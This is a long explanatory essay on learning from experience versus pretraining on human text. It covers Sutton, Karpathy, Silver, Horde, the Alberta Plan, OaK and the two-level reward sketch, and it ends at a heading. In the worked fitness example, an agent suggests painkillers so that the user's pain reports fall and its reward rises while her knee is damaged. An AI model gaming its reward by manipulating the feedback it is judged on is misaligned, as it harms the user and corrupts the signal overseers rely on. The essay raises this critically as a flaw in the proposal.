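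By these tests, today's leading models have reached the third scope, since they take in images and sound and do many tasks that are impossible without sight, such as reading a photographed chart. They have partly reached the fourth. An agent that uses a web browser sees the results of its own actions, and the possible results on the open internet are too many to list, but it learns nothing about weight or texture from browsing.

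The fifth scope has mostly not been reached. Bisk and colleagues meant a persistent agent that learns from the effects of its words. Chatbots talk to people, but the weights of most models stay fixed while people use them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, mentions an exception, the programming tool Cursor, whose makers update its code-completion model with data from many users at once.

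The scopes have worked better for describing what a learner can do than for predicting what text can't teach. Bisk and colleagues expected that even a learner with hours of video would be unable to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee. Language models now answer that easily, perhaps partly because the question has been on the internet since 2020. Progress did not stall either, although reinforcement learning after pretraining accounts for some of the later gains.

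### Sutton: prediction without a goal

Sutton was surprised by how well neural networks handled language, but he still thinks predicting text is the wrong place to start. He defines intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, and told Patel in 2025 that language models have no goals. When Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this is not a real goal because predicting a token doesn't influence the world.

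Sutton also thinks that a model can't get knowledge from human text. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six can check by going there at half past five. The belief is about what will happen, so events can correct it. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, and nothing in pretraining shows whether saying it would have been a good move. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said the answer wasn't a substantive prediction because the model wouldn't change if the user replied differently.

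Many researchers see pretraining as a prior, a reasonable first guess that later experience can improve. Sutton rejects this too, arguing that a first guess has to be a guess at some truth and that pretraining doesn't define the right thing to say.

Sutton's argument goes too far as a claim about text. A laboratory report describes a procedure and then its result, so a model that predicts the next line well has to predict an outcome. Sutton is right that the model can't choose the procedure or repeat it when the result looks odd. His point about goals also applies much less once developers add a reward. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case because it consists of working out the consequences of known rules, while an agent has to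 learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that AI researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, and that methods able to use more computation kept overtaking those programs. Supporters of language models often cite the essay because the models improve with computation. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example, because they use enormous amounts of computation but get their knowledge from people, and the internet is finite. He sees no reason in principle why a system can't start from human knowledge and then learn for itself, but he says that in practice researchers become attached to the human knowledge and get stuck.

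### Karpathy: pretraining in place of evolution

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, conceded part of this. People write the text that language models learn from, select the examples for later training, and choose the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody has an algorithm that can simply run and learn everything from its own experience.

Karpathy doubted that such an algorithm exists. People who think it does usually point to AlphaZero and to animals. He considered Go too simple and closed to be a useful guide, calling it "a harder version of tic tac toe", and he thought animals start with a great deal already in place. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it would not manage if it began by moving its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning agent does.

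Evolution prepared the zebra's brain over a very long time. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining puts billions of weights into a reasonable starting state, which trial and error can then improve. Karpathy's own web-using agent at OpenAI started without pretraining.

In Karpathy's terms, developers are therefore making "ghosts", imitations of human documents, instead of animals. He thinks further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay as different as planes and birds. He put his uncertainty about all this at a "double digit" percentage.

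Patel later raised a good objection to the analogy. By his count the human genome holds about three gigabytes. Recording even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take about 12,500 gigabytes. The genome is therefore too small to store a person's knowledge the way pretrained weights store a model's. Evolution seems to have supplied a way of learning instead.

Karpathy mostly agreed, and said that pretraining both fills a network with knowledge and builds general abilities such as in-context learning. He would like to keep the abilities and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on that knowledge and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. This puts him closer to Sutton than the evolution analogy suggests, since both care more about how well a system learns than how much it already knows.

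### What babies and zebras can settle

Sutton's account of how infants learn to move is well supported. Infants wave their hands and shift their eyes, and no one gives them examples of the right muscle movements. Javed adds that no one could, because bodies differ. If he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound. Karpathy accepts that animals don't learn from examples the way language models do.

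Patel's best counterexample was seal hunting in the Arctic. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the technique has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to imitate the last. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to basic trial and error. When Patel pointed out that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, Sutton answered that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

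Research on children gives some support to the view that acting matters. Bisk and colleagues cite studies in which children had trouble applying what they learned from picture books and tablets to real objects. They also cite Hespos and Spelke, who found that infants form categories before they have words for them. The infant finding fits Karpathy's picture too, since categories that appear so early may owe something to evolution.

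The zebra is an illustration, not an experiment, but it is true that newborn animals are not blank. The example is weaker support for using text in place of evolution, because a zebra is born with balance, sight and control of its legs, which a model can't get from documents. Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills and hardly at all for solving problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because assuming the opposite helps him predict how people behave, himself included. Neither offers experimental evidence.

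Facts about children don't carry over directly to machines. Bisk and colleagues report strong evidence that children need more than speech to learn a language, but language models became fluent from text alone, using vastly more words than any child hears.

### Fossil fuel

David Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience. In April 2026 he compared human data to "a kind of fossil fuel" that had provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel, according to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. The company uses no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital.

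The comparison fits the limited supply of text but not the burning, because a model does not use up the text it learns from. The text's content is a more important limit than its quantity. Silver imagines a language model in an age when everyone believed that the Earth was flat. He says that unless it could interact with the world, it would still believe this, even if it kept improving its own code.

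A clever reader of that age's books might have concluded from the evidence in sailors' reports and eclipse records that the Earth is not flat. But pretraining rewards a model for reproducing what the books say, including their mistakes. Silver's example is a good argument against learning from text alone, but a weaker one against a pretrained model that can run experiments and learn from the results.

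Sutton made much the same distinction in June 2026, as The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports. He described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. He said ordinary generative models produce variations but can't evaluate them. He named AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among the systems capable of "true discovery", because a proof checker or a program's tests can evaluate their work. Claude Code is built on a language model pretrained on human text, and AlphaProof started from human proofs.

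This is strong evidence against the claim that a system which begins with human data is limited to what people already know, at least for checkable tasks. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that no program can check. Systems that start without human data may still eventually overtake the others, as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo. Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI expect language models to advance much further, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Silver's company, which investors valued at $5.1 billion, could provide the first large test outside games of learning without human data.

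Sutton and Javed have narrowed their objection. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining. They object that the weights stop changing once people start using the model. Javed doesn't think developers can fix this by continuing to update an existing model. He thinks a model has to learn how to keep learning while it acquires its first knowledge, so developers would have to train a new one from the beginning.

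## Learning for a lifetime from one stream: the Alberta Plan and OaK, 2011 to 2026

Javed's idea that a system should never stop learning comes from a research programme that Sutton and others at the University of Alberta began long before language models worked well. An agent in this programme gets a single stream of experience, with no resets, and has to learn from it while working. The programme now has a written twelve-step plan that ends with complete agents. Some of its main ideas appeared earlier, in experiments with a robot.

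### Horde: many questions for one robot

A value function answers one question, which is how much reward will follow. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, used the same method for questions that have nothing to do with reward, so that a robot could build up knowledge of its surroundings without a teacher. They called the result a general value function. Four choices define each question:

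- a policy, meaning how the robot would behave
- a signal to add up at every step, in place of the reward
- a condition for stopping
- a final amount to add when it stops

One example is the question "How long until I hit something if I drive forward?" The policy is to drive forward, the signal is 1 at every step, the question ends when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, and the final amount is 0. The total is therefore the number of steps until the obstacle. The robot's steps lasted about 30 milliseconds, so an answer of 50 means about 1.5 seconds. The robot can check the answer by driving forward and counting the steps.

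Each question had its own small learner, which Sutton and colleagues called a demon. Prediction demons learned what would follow from a fixed policy, and control demons looked for the policy that would maximise the total. Demons could also use one another's answers. For example, one could learn to recognise a nearby obstacle, and another could use its answer to predict whether following a wall to its end would lead to one.

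A robot can do only one thing at a time, so most demons have to learn from behaviour that doesn't match their question. Researchers call this off-policy learning. Horde's algorithm kept a fading record of recent situations for each demon, and at every step multiplied it by

(probability of the action under the demon's policy) / (probability of the action under the robot's actual policy)

If a demon predicts what would happen if the robot always drove forward, and the robot drives forward a third of the time, the ratio is 3 when the robot drives forward and 0 otherwise. The demon therefore learns only from short stretches of forward driving.

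Sutton and colleagues tested this on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects. It could drive into walls for hours without damage. One demon learned to accurately predict the time to reach an obstacle. Another learned to predict how long a spinning wheel takes to stop, first on carpet, then with the robot hanging in the air, then on a wooden floor. Its predictions became inaccurate after each change, then recovered.

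In a third experiment, the robot randomly spun left, spun right or stopped, while eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. After 100,000 steps, or almost three hours, all eight had learned nearly the best possible policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight one after another would have taken twice as long as training them together. The time saved would grow with the number of demons.

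The team ran thousands of demons at once in real time on laptops, although the detailed results come from runs with one or eight demons. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), White, Modayil and Sutton report that they had since got a robot to learn thousands of predictions accurately in real time, but only about one policy at a time. They wanted to remove that limit.

Horde was a method for acquiring knowledge, and Sutton and colleagues said little about how a robot should use that knowledge. One of their experiments also departed from the single stream, because a demon learned to drive towards a light in two passes over data recorded during 8.5 hours of random wandering.

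### An agent with no training phase

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out how to build a whole agent from such pieces, with a target of five to ten years. The agent learns only from its observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets or access to the environment's inner workings.

Their most unusual rule is temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment the same way. There is no separate training period. If the agent learns, plans, invents new features (signals computed from its observations) or sets itself new tasks, it does so at every step. The rule is partly meant to keep the research simple, and the three accept that they may sometimes have to break it.

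The plan starts with a base agent that has four parts:

- Perception turns the stream of observations into a summary of the past, which serves as the agent's state.
- Reactive policies choose actions from that state. One policy pursues the reward, and others may pursue other goals.
- Value functions estimate how well each policy will do.
- A transition model, the plan's name for a world model, predicts the next state and reward.

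Perception, the main policy and the value functions have to finish computing at every step so that the agent reacts quickly. Planning runs in the background whenever there is time. A quick policy might make a harmless move while planning searches for a better one, as a chess player waits until she is sure before committing to a plan.

Bowling and Pilarski founded DeepMind's Alberta office with Sutton in 2017. After DeepMind closed it, Sutton planned a non-profit group, OpenMind Research, to carry out the Alberta Plan, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023).

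### The twelve steps

The steps fall into six groups.

| Steps | Subject | What researchers should get working |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Representation | Predicting a changing quantity from given features, then inventing new features and discarding poor ones |
| 3–4 | Prediction and control | The same for sequences of events, with Horde's kind of question, and then for choosing actions |
| 5–6 | Problems without an end | Learning from the average reward per step |
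| 7–9 | Planning | A first complete agent that plans with a one-step model, and ways to choose what to plan about |
| 10–11 | Abstraction | An agent that sets its own subtasks, plans with the results and replaces whatever proves useless |
| 12 | Intelligence amplification | An agent that helps another agent, or a person, to make decisions |

Steps 5 and 6 deal with the endless sum of rewards that a lifelong agent receives. Discounting is one way to handle such a sum, but the plan prefers to compare each reward with the agent's long-run average. If an agent averages a reward of 2 per step, and a certain state leads to rewards of 5, 2, 2, 2 and so on, that state is worth 3 more than average.

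The order is only a guide. A complete agent needs working parts, but nobody can be sure which parts it needs until someone has built one. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski therefore expected people to work on the parts and the whole agent at once, and to waste some effort.

### Why start with something so plain

In step 1, a learner receives an endless series of inputs, each a list of numbers, and predicts one output by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. The correct weights drift slowly, so the learner has to keep adjusting its own. The plan's principle is to take on each hard problem as early as possible, in the simplest setting where it occurs, and solve it fully there. This also makes failures easier to understand. When a large network does badly at a video game, the cause could be its memory, exploration, perception or learning rule, whereas in step 1 only the learning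 rule can be at fault.

Step 1 addresses how far to move each weight after an error. Most methods start from one step size that an expert has to choose. A large step size lets the learner adapt quickly but also makes it react to noise. Under the plan, the agent learns a separate step size for each weight, which is a form of learning how to learn.

Sutton published one such method, called IDBD, in 1992. *Learning to Forget*, a paper on continual learning from April 2026, sets out its steps (*Learning to Forget* (2026) also combines it with a rule that shrinks weights over time). For each weight w, with input x and prediction error δ:

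β becomes β + θ × δ × x × h

α = e^β

w becomes w + α × δ × x

Here α is the weight's own step size, β is its logarithm, θ is a small constant, and h is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. Suppose θ = 0.01, x = 1 and h = 0.5, so the weight has recently been rising. An error of 2 raises the weight again and adds 0.01 to β, which makes the step size about 1% larger, while an error of −2 lowers the weight and makes the step size about 1% smaller. Step sizes therefore grow for informative inputs, which tend to push their weights the same way several times in a row, and shrink for noisy inputs, which push their weights back and forth.

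In *Swift-Sarsa*, Javed and Sutton (2025) extended a related method to choosing actions and tested it on a simple benchmark in which only a few input signals matter and the rest are noise whose character keeps changing. The agent learned to credit the relevant signals without being told which they were. This is the kind of result the plan's early steps should produce. It is useful evidence about the learning rule, but far from a demonstration of general ability.

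### A world too big to finish learning

Sutton and Javed base their case for lifelong learning on the big world hypothesis, which Javed wrote up in a paper of that name. They think the world will always be too complex for any agent to model fully, if only because it contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot fully model each other. The best approximation an agent can manage therefore depends on which part of the world it is currently in, so it has to keep learning as that changes.

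The Critterbot's stopping experiment is a small example. The demon's only input was the speed of the wheel, divided into eight ranges, with no information about the floor. If stopping took 20 steps on carpet and 40 on wood, a demon that learned from both surfaces and then stopped learning would predict about 30 and be off by about 10 on each. A demon that kept learning would be wrong for a while after each change of floor and nearly right the rest of the time. The physics of carpet and wood never changed, so continual learning helps even in a world with fixed laws, as long as the learner is too small to represent all of it.

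A larger demon with a camera could recognise the floor and store two answers. The hypothesis implies that something else, such as wear in the motors, would then exceed its capacity. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from it how much a particular agent would lose if it stopped learning. A very large network that has seen most situations may lose little for a long time, particularly if it can take in new facts through its prompt.

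Javed told Sequoia Capital about people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depended on that sense, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Javed wants artificial systems to be able to replace knowledge in the same way when something that has been true for 20 years stops being true.

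### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Neural networks face two separate problems in continual learning. One is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities, which researchers noticed in the 1980s, according to University of Alberta course slides. The other is loss of plasticity, which means a network gets worse at learning anything new.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network to tell apart two classes of photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, using 600 pictures of each class, and tested it on 100 others of each. Then they gave the same network two new classes, and so on for thousands of tasks. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done at least as well on late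 tasks as on early ones. A network trained in the standard way got up to 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model.

They saw the same thing in other settings. In one, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. By the end it was about 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. In another, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning method did well at first and then got much worse.

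This happens partly because many units in the network stop responding to almost any input, and some weights grow very large. A network starts with varied random weights, which training can select from. Ordinary training, known as backpropagation, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, but it never adds new variety.

Continual backpropagation scores each unit by how strongly it responds and how much the next layer relies on it, and occasionally resets a unit with one of the lowest scores. The reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the network's output doesn't jump. New units can't be reset for a while, which gives them time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced 1 unit in 100,000 per step, or about one every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units. With continual backpropagation,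 networks kept their ability to learn through the long ImageNet sequence. In the walking experiment, a version that also discouraged large weights did much better than the standard method.

The result is strong evidence that standard training makes networks gradually less able to learn, since it held for several kinds of problem and many settings. It is weaker evidence that lifelong learning is within reach, because Dohare and colleagues scored the ImageNet network only on its current pair of classes and so did not measure forgetting. Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable" too, with a separate step size for every weight, though nobody has yet shown this in a large network. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change.

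### One example at a time

Deep reinforcement learning usually avoids these problems by storing experience and reusing it in batches, as DeepMind's Atari agents did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* calls the alternative streaming learning, in which an agent learns from its latest experience and then discards it. The field's older algorithms worked this way.

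Storing everything takes a lot of space over a lifetime. A robot that takes ten steps a second makes about 315 million observations a year, and at 100 kilobytes each they would fill about 30 terabytes. But stored data can be reused. MuZero got more out of each game by going back over it with a better network, which a streaming agent can't do because it sees everything only once.

In the simple version of streaming, an agent updates its whole network after each example, which Javed says destroys much of what it knew. Cursor's makers avoid this by pooling data from many users, but a personal assistant learning one user's habits has only that user's stream.

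### OaK, step by step

The eleventh step of the plan is an agent called Oak, which Sutton developed into the main subject of his talks. The name, now usually written OaK, stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door and stop when you reach it". Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options to the end. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the summary of a talk by Sutton, lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating abstractions in five stages.

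A robot that carries medicines around a hospital might get a reward of 1 for each delivery, and lose 0.01 for every second that passes and 0.5 each time it bumps into someone.

**Construct a feature.** The robot already has signals for the hum of a motor and for a bright vertical gap. Without being told what a lift is, it tries many combinations of its signals and finds one that is high whenever a lift is standing open in front of it. Deliveries often follow soon afterwards, so the robot ranks this feature highly.

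**Pose a subtask.** The robot sets itself the task of reaching a state where the feature is high. It keeps its ordinary rewards and adds a bonus, say 1, for stopping there. The plan calls this kind of subtask "reward-respecting". A short cut through a crowded waiting room takes 20 seconds but usually involves a collision, so it is worth 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. The long corridor takes 40 seconds and is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the subtask rewarded only reaching the lift quickly, the robot would choose the waiting room.

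**Learn an option.** The robot finds a good policy for the subtask by practising, or by learning off-policy while it does other jobs. It learns to go down the corridor, press the button, wait, and stop when the door opens.

The robot learns a model of the option, which predicts the outcome of following it from different places without predicting each step in between. From the pharmacy, the model predicts that the option will take about 40 seconds, incur a penalty of 0.4 and end in front of an open lift.

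**Plan with the model.** A nurse upstairs needs a delivery. The robot acts ten times a second, so planning one step at a time would take hundreds of predictions just to reach the lift, and small errors would add up. With option models it needs only three predictions. They give a penalty of 0.4 for reaching the lift, 0.2 for riding it and 0.3 for going on to the ward. The total is 0.9, compared with 1.5 for a ramp the robot already knows. Planning therefore raises the value of heading for the lift, and the robot's policy changes before it has ever made this delivery.

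The cycle then repeats, and features that help in planning are used to build more abstract ones, such as "the lift is busy at this time of day". The agent also tracks how useful each feature, subtask, option and model has been. If the hospital closes the lift for good, the lift's model stops being useful in plans, and the agent eventually replaces the subtask with one for a different feature.

The plan also describes combining options through an "option keyboard", in which each subtask is a key and the agent can play several keys at once, like a chord. The hospital robot might combine reaching the lift with staying near a charging point.

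Sutton compares this to play. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026, he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and said it was setting itself problems, such as whether it could make a sound happen again. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he considers this a core part of intelligence, and that no designer could build in every possible problem beforehand. Javed's example is elite athletes, who invent odd names for very specific things they do, or do them without naming them.

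An OaK agent would also write its own curriculum, which avoids a problem with the staged plans of the 2010s, where people had to write every lesson. The quality of the curriculum would depend on how the agent ranks its features, because a poor ranking would lead it to practise things that aren't useful.

### What works and what doesn't

Sutton acknowledged gaps in OaK when he presented it at a reinforcement learning conference in 2025. According to notes by the blogger galtay, he divided the work into eight jobs that run in parallel and marked the progress on each. Some seemed done, and some would be done if continual deep learning and meta-learning worked. For others there were many ideas but no specific proposal, and the rest seemed easy but had to wait.

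The later stages have the most evidence. Sutton, Machado and colleagues ran the stages from subtask to planning in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in small grid worlds of two and four rooms. Subtasks that kept the ordinary rewards produced more useful options for planning than other kinds did. But the researchers ran these stages one after another, and an OaK agent would have to run them all at once, with each part changing while the others depend on it.

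Sutton named two unsolved problems in his 2026 lecture, The Tech reports. One is making new features out of features the agent made itself. The other is reliable continual learning, which he said the field has needed for 40 years. He said the lack of it is the main reason he has no large-scale examples of OaK to show. He had said much the same a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*.

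This affects most of the architecture, because policies, values, options and models all have to learn continually. It also means that the programme is still stuck on the early steps of its plan. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that step 2, continual deep learning, is almost the most important step because it makes the rest possible.

In the same interview he suggested that no one in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it. MuZero is a counterexample. Javed made a narrower claim, that nobody had done it with abstractions the system discovered for itself.

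### Oak Lab

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab in Toronto. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, they eventually want to run a trillion-parameter agent, including all its learning and planning, on 20 watts, about as much power as the human brain uses.

Javed accepts that this is impossible with current technology, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. The argument for it depends on better hardware. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so something that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 watts then. Javed thinks the right algorithms could already use less than 2,000 watts. He and Sutton have not demonstrated this, and the calculation assumes that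 efficiency will keep improving at the old rate for another decade.

Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, and the company expects this to save a great deal of computation. Its first research post addresses the problem in step 1 of the Alberta Plan. Standard training methods attribute each error to all of a network's parameters, so the network learns noise along with real patterns. Sutton and Javed compared these methods with IDBD and with NetworkIDBD, a new version for neural networks. In their tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where the standard method failed, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own*. This result fits the plan, but it is evidence about a learning rule, and the post did not present an agent that people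 would recognise as general.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly point out that the programme has worked for 15 years on robots in pens, grid worlds and streams of numbers, while language models learned to do thousands of useful things. Even its test worlds are still at an early stage, and *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has only recently introduced a lightweight testbed for never-ending learning. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski expected slow progress, and warned in 2022 that their first complete agent might not be very impressive. Javed adds that any new approach has to do worse before it does better, and that large companies can't accept this because they have products to sell. That may be true, but an approach that never does better would also do worse at first. The plan's own schedule, which ends between 2027 and 2032, is a fairer test.

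A second complaint is that the agents ignore human knowledge. Dwarkesh Patel argued after his interview with Sutton that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because a model of what people say gives a learner a good starting point for finding out how the world works. He also thought that some future way of adjusting language models during use might provide continual learning, which developers are now trying to achieve. The Alberta Plan had already accepted that human input can improve performance, but left it out because it usually doesn't scale with computing power. Sutton also expects the starting point to matter less, since people could copy an experienced agent and let the copy go on learning. Javed would let agents learn from human culture as one part of their experience. Neither Sutton's reply nor Javed's helps with the first agent, which has no experienced agent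 to copy and would have to learn a great deal before it could use a library.

The slow pace of real experience may be the hardest problem. AdA needed about 420 years of simulated play before it could learn new tasks quickly. A single robot can't gather that much experience in any useful time, and an agent designed not to replay old data can't use replay to make up the difference. The programme instead tries to learn more from each second of experience. Horde's demons all learned at once from the same behaviour, and an OaK agent would also practise using its learned model. Sutton and Javed object that people have to build simulators and notice when they are wrong, whereas an agent can correct its own model as it goes. The approach is reasonable in principle, but its best support so far is a test with eight demons on a spinning robot, where the saving was a factor of two.

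An agent that never stops changing is also harder to trust. Developers can test a language model before release because its weights then stay fixed, but a test of an OaK agent would be out of date as soon as the agent learned something else. Sutton recognises a version of this problem. He told Sequoia Capital that the lab's biggest ambition is a mind that keeps its own knowledge consistent as it learns, instead of "drifting off into crazy land". The plan includes a way to discard features and options that don't help the agent get reward, but that doesn't guarantee that what remains is true or what the agent's owners would want.

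## The 2025 proposal for an "era of experience", and its critics

In April 2025, while the Alberta Plan was still on its early steps, Sutton and David Silver published a much more confident forecast, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They wrote the essay, about eight pages without its references, as a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They predict that agents learning mainly from experience will exceed human ability in many fields, and that the data these agents generate will eventually dwarf the human data in today's systems. The essay contains no experiments or equations.

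They also thought that 2025 technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that the field still lacks reliable continual learning. In a footnote, they narrow the gap a little by counting any adaptation to experience as learning, whether it changes a network's weights or only the contents of its prompt. By that standard, which is much lower than the Alberta Plan's, a programming agent that reads an error message and tries again is already learning from experience.

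### Three eras

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI by what systems learned from. In the era of simulation, game-playing agents such as AlphaZero discovered new strategies, but each could do only what it had practised. In the era of human data, a single language model could do many kinds of task, but it learned from people and, they argue, can't get far past what people know. The era of experience should combine a language model's breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things.

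Silver and Sutton think the field gave up too much when it turned to text. Once developers began training language models on people's ratings of their answers, several older parts of reinforcement learning seemed unnecessary. Human raters replaced value functions, a good start from human data reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models and long-term planning. Silver and Sutton want all of these back, in versions that can work on a stream of experience that has not yet ended.

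Silver and Sutton argue that the shift to learning from experience is needed now because the best human data in mathematics, programming and science will soon run out. They say that any fixed method of making synthetic data will become too easy for a strong agent, while an agent's own experience gets harder as the agent improves. They cite AlphaProof and the language model DeepSeek-R1, both of which improved by trial and error, as signs that the shift had begun.

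### Four features

Silver and Sutton expect agents in the new era to learn from long, continuous streams of experience. They say the language models of the time work in short episodes and carry over little or nothing from one to the next. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could instead follow sleep, activity and diet for many months and change its advice as it learned what worked. An agent could also accept a short-term loss for a later gain. For example, a language tutor might have a student speak only Spanish for two weeks, even though the student would do badly, because the student would be more fluent by the summer.

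The agents would also act and observe in more ways than chatbots do. A chatbot exchanges text with people through a special channel, while animals communicate using the same kind of muscle control as in their other actions, so a dog barks much as it runs. Silver and Sutton expect agents to use ordinary screens and buttons when they work with people, and to run code directly when they work alone. A scientific agent might monitor environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. Silver and Sutton see the start of this in programming agents, which at first copied human examples of using tools and later learned by running code and observing the result.

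Rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from the consequences of an action. The essay lists many possible signals, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, sales, "likes" and a user's own report of how bad a headache is.

Finally, agents would plan and reason, though not necessarily as humans do. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thinking, and expect self-taught systems to find better ones. They add that an agent trained to copy human reasoning inherits its mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by testing ideas against the world, and an agent could do the same with a world model that it keeps correcting. Before recommending a gym or a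 health podcast, it would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say about it.

The historical examples support testing ideas against the world but not abandoning human language, because the scientists who replaced Newton's mechanics wrote their reasoning in German and English. An agent could think in English and still run experiments. This would also have an advantage, since Silver and Sutton concede that systems may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking.

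### A reward that the user can correct

"Reward is enough" had suggested that one simple reward could produce general intelligence. An agent that pursues a single fixed signal is not much use to someone who wants help with different things, so Silver and Sutton sketch a reward with two levels. The lower level is a neural network that computes a number from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and the agent tries to maximise that number. If the user asks to get fitter, it might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user's feedback on how satisfied she is adjusts the network.

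The essay leaves the example there, but some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose the network starts with a very simple formula:

reward = thousands of steps a day + hours of sleep + beats by which resting heart rate is below 70

The agent first suggests a moderate plan of walking. Later it finds that a punishing plan scores higher.

| | Before | Moderate plan | Punishing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
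| Steps a day | 6,000 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of sleep | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Resting heart rate | 68 | 66 | 62 |
| **Reward** | **15** | **21** | **37** |
| Pain, as the user reports it (0 to 10) | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 10) | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| **Reward after correction** | **11** | **17** | **9** |

On the punishing plan every signal in the formula improves, but the user has a bad knee and sleeps nine hours because she is exhausted. Her satisfaction falls to 2, so the network has to change. The punishing plan would still come first with any positive weights on the three signals, because it scores higher on all of them, so the network needs either a different kind of formula or another signal. For example, a formula that subtracts a point, instead of adding one, for every thousand steps beyond 10,000 would cut the punishing plan's reward to 17, below the moderate plan's 21.

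Suppose it also subtracts 4 points for each point of pain she reports. The rewards become 11, 17 and 9, in the same order as her satisfaction, and the agent now does best by going back to the moderate plan. If it subtracted only 3 points, the moderate plan would still come first, but the punishing plan would score 16 and doing nothing would score 12, although she prefers doing nothing to the punishing plan.

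This division of labour is attractive because a wearable device that takes a reading every minute provides about 10,000 readings a week, while the user might give one rating. Silver and Sutton write that a little human data could support a lot of learning without people. A network can also represent goals that a weighted sum can't, but it would have to learn them from a few ratings.

The correction comes only after the user has been hurt and has said so, which is acceptable for a sore knee but not for irreversible harm. It also depends on reports that the agent can influence. If the agent suggests painkillers and her pain rating drops to 1, the punishing plan scores 37 − 4 = 33, by far the best result, and she may be satisfied with it until her knee gives out.

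Silver and Sutton present this as one possible approach and give no algorithm for it. They don't say how the network would choose its first signals, how often feedback should change the network, or how the agent would adjust to each change. Adjusting would be difficult, because an agent that had spent months learning the value of each situation under the old reward would keep acting on those values until it learned new ones.

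### Is there a ceiling on imitation?

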